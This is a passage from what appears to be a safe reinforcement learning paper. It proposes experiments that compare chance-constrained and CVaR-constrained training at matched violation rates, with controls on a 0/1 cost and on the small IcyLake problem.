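The experimenter would then train both versions at several tolerances and choose a pair with equal violation rates. For example, the chance-constrained version might have a 2% violation rate when trained at a 2% tolerance, and the CVaR version might have the same rate when trained at 5%. Comparing the rewards and CVaRs of these two policies would show whether CVaR training makes failures less severe at the same frequency, and how much it reduces reward. For a designer who cares about the tail average, the experimenter would choose a second pair with equal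 CVaRs and compare their rewards and violation rates.

The experimenter should estimate both risk measures on runs that were not used to choose the pair. At a violation rate of 2%, about 5,000 runs give a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and CVaR at ε = 0.02 is then the average of the worst 100 runs. Results should be reported separately for each seed, because an average violation rate of 2% could come from 30 acceptable policies or from a few very dangerous ones.

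Two control experiments would help identify optimiser error. The first would use the 0/1 cost, for which the two constraints can be made equivalent, for example with a CVaR limit of 0.5 at a tolerance of 4% and a failure limit of 2%. Any difference between the trained policies must then come from training. The second would use a problem small enough to solve exactly, such as IcyLake. It has 16 tiles, and with d = 5.5 a planner needs only seven budget levels, one for each count from zero to five icy visits and one for six or more. Even with a separate table for each time step, the planner could compute the best possible reward under each constraint. Comparing these rewards with Canary's 0.67 would show how much reward Canary loses to its stricter constraint and how much to its optimiser.

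The test should also include a mean constraint with a reduced limit, since this was enough in the locomotion tasks. At least some tasks should let the policy influence how bad its failures are, since otherwise a CVaR constraint adds little to a chance constraint with a smaller tolerance.
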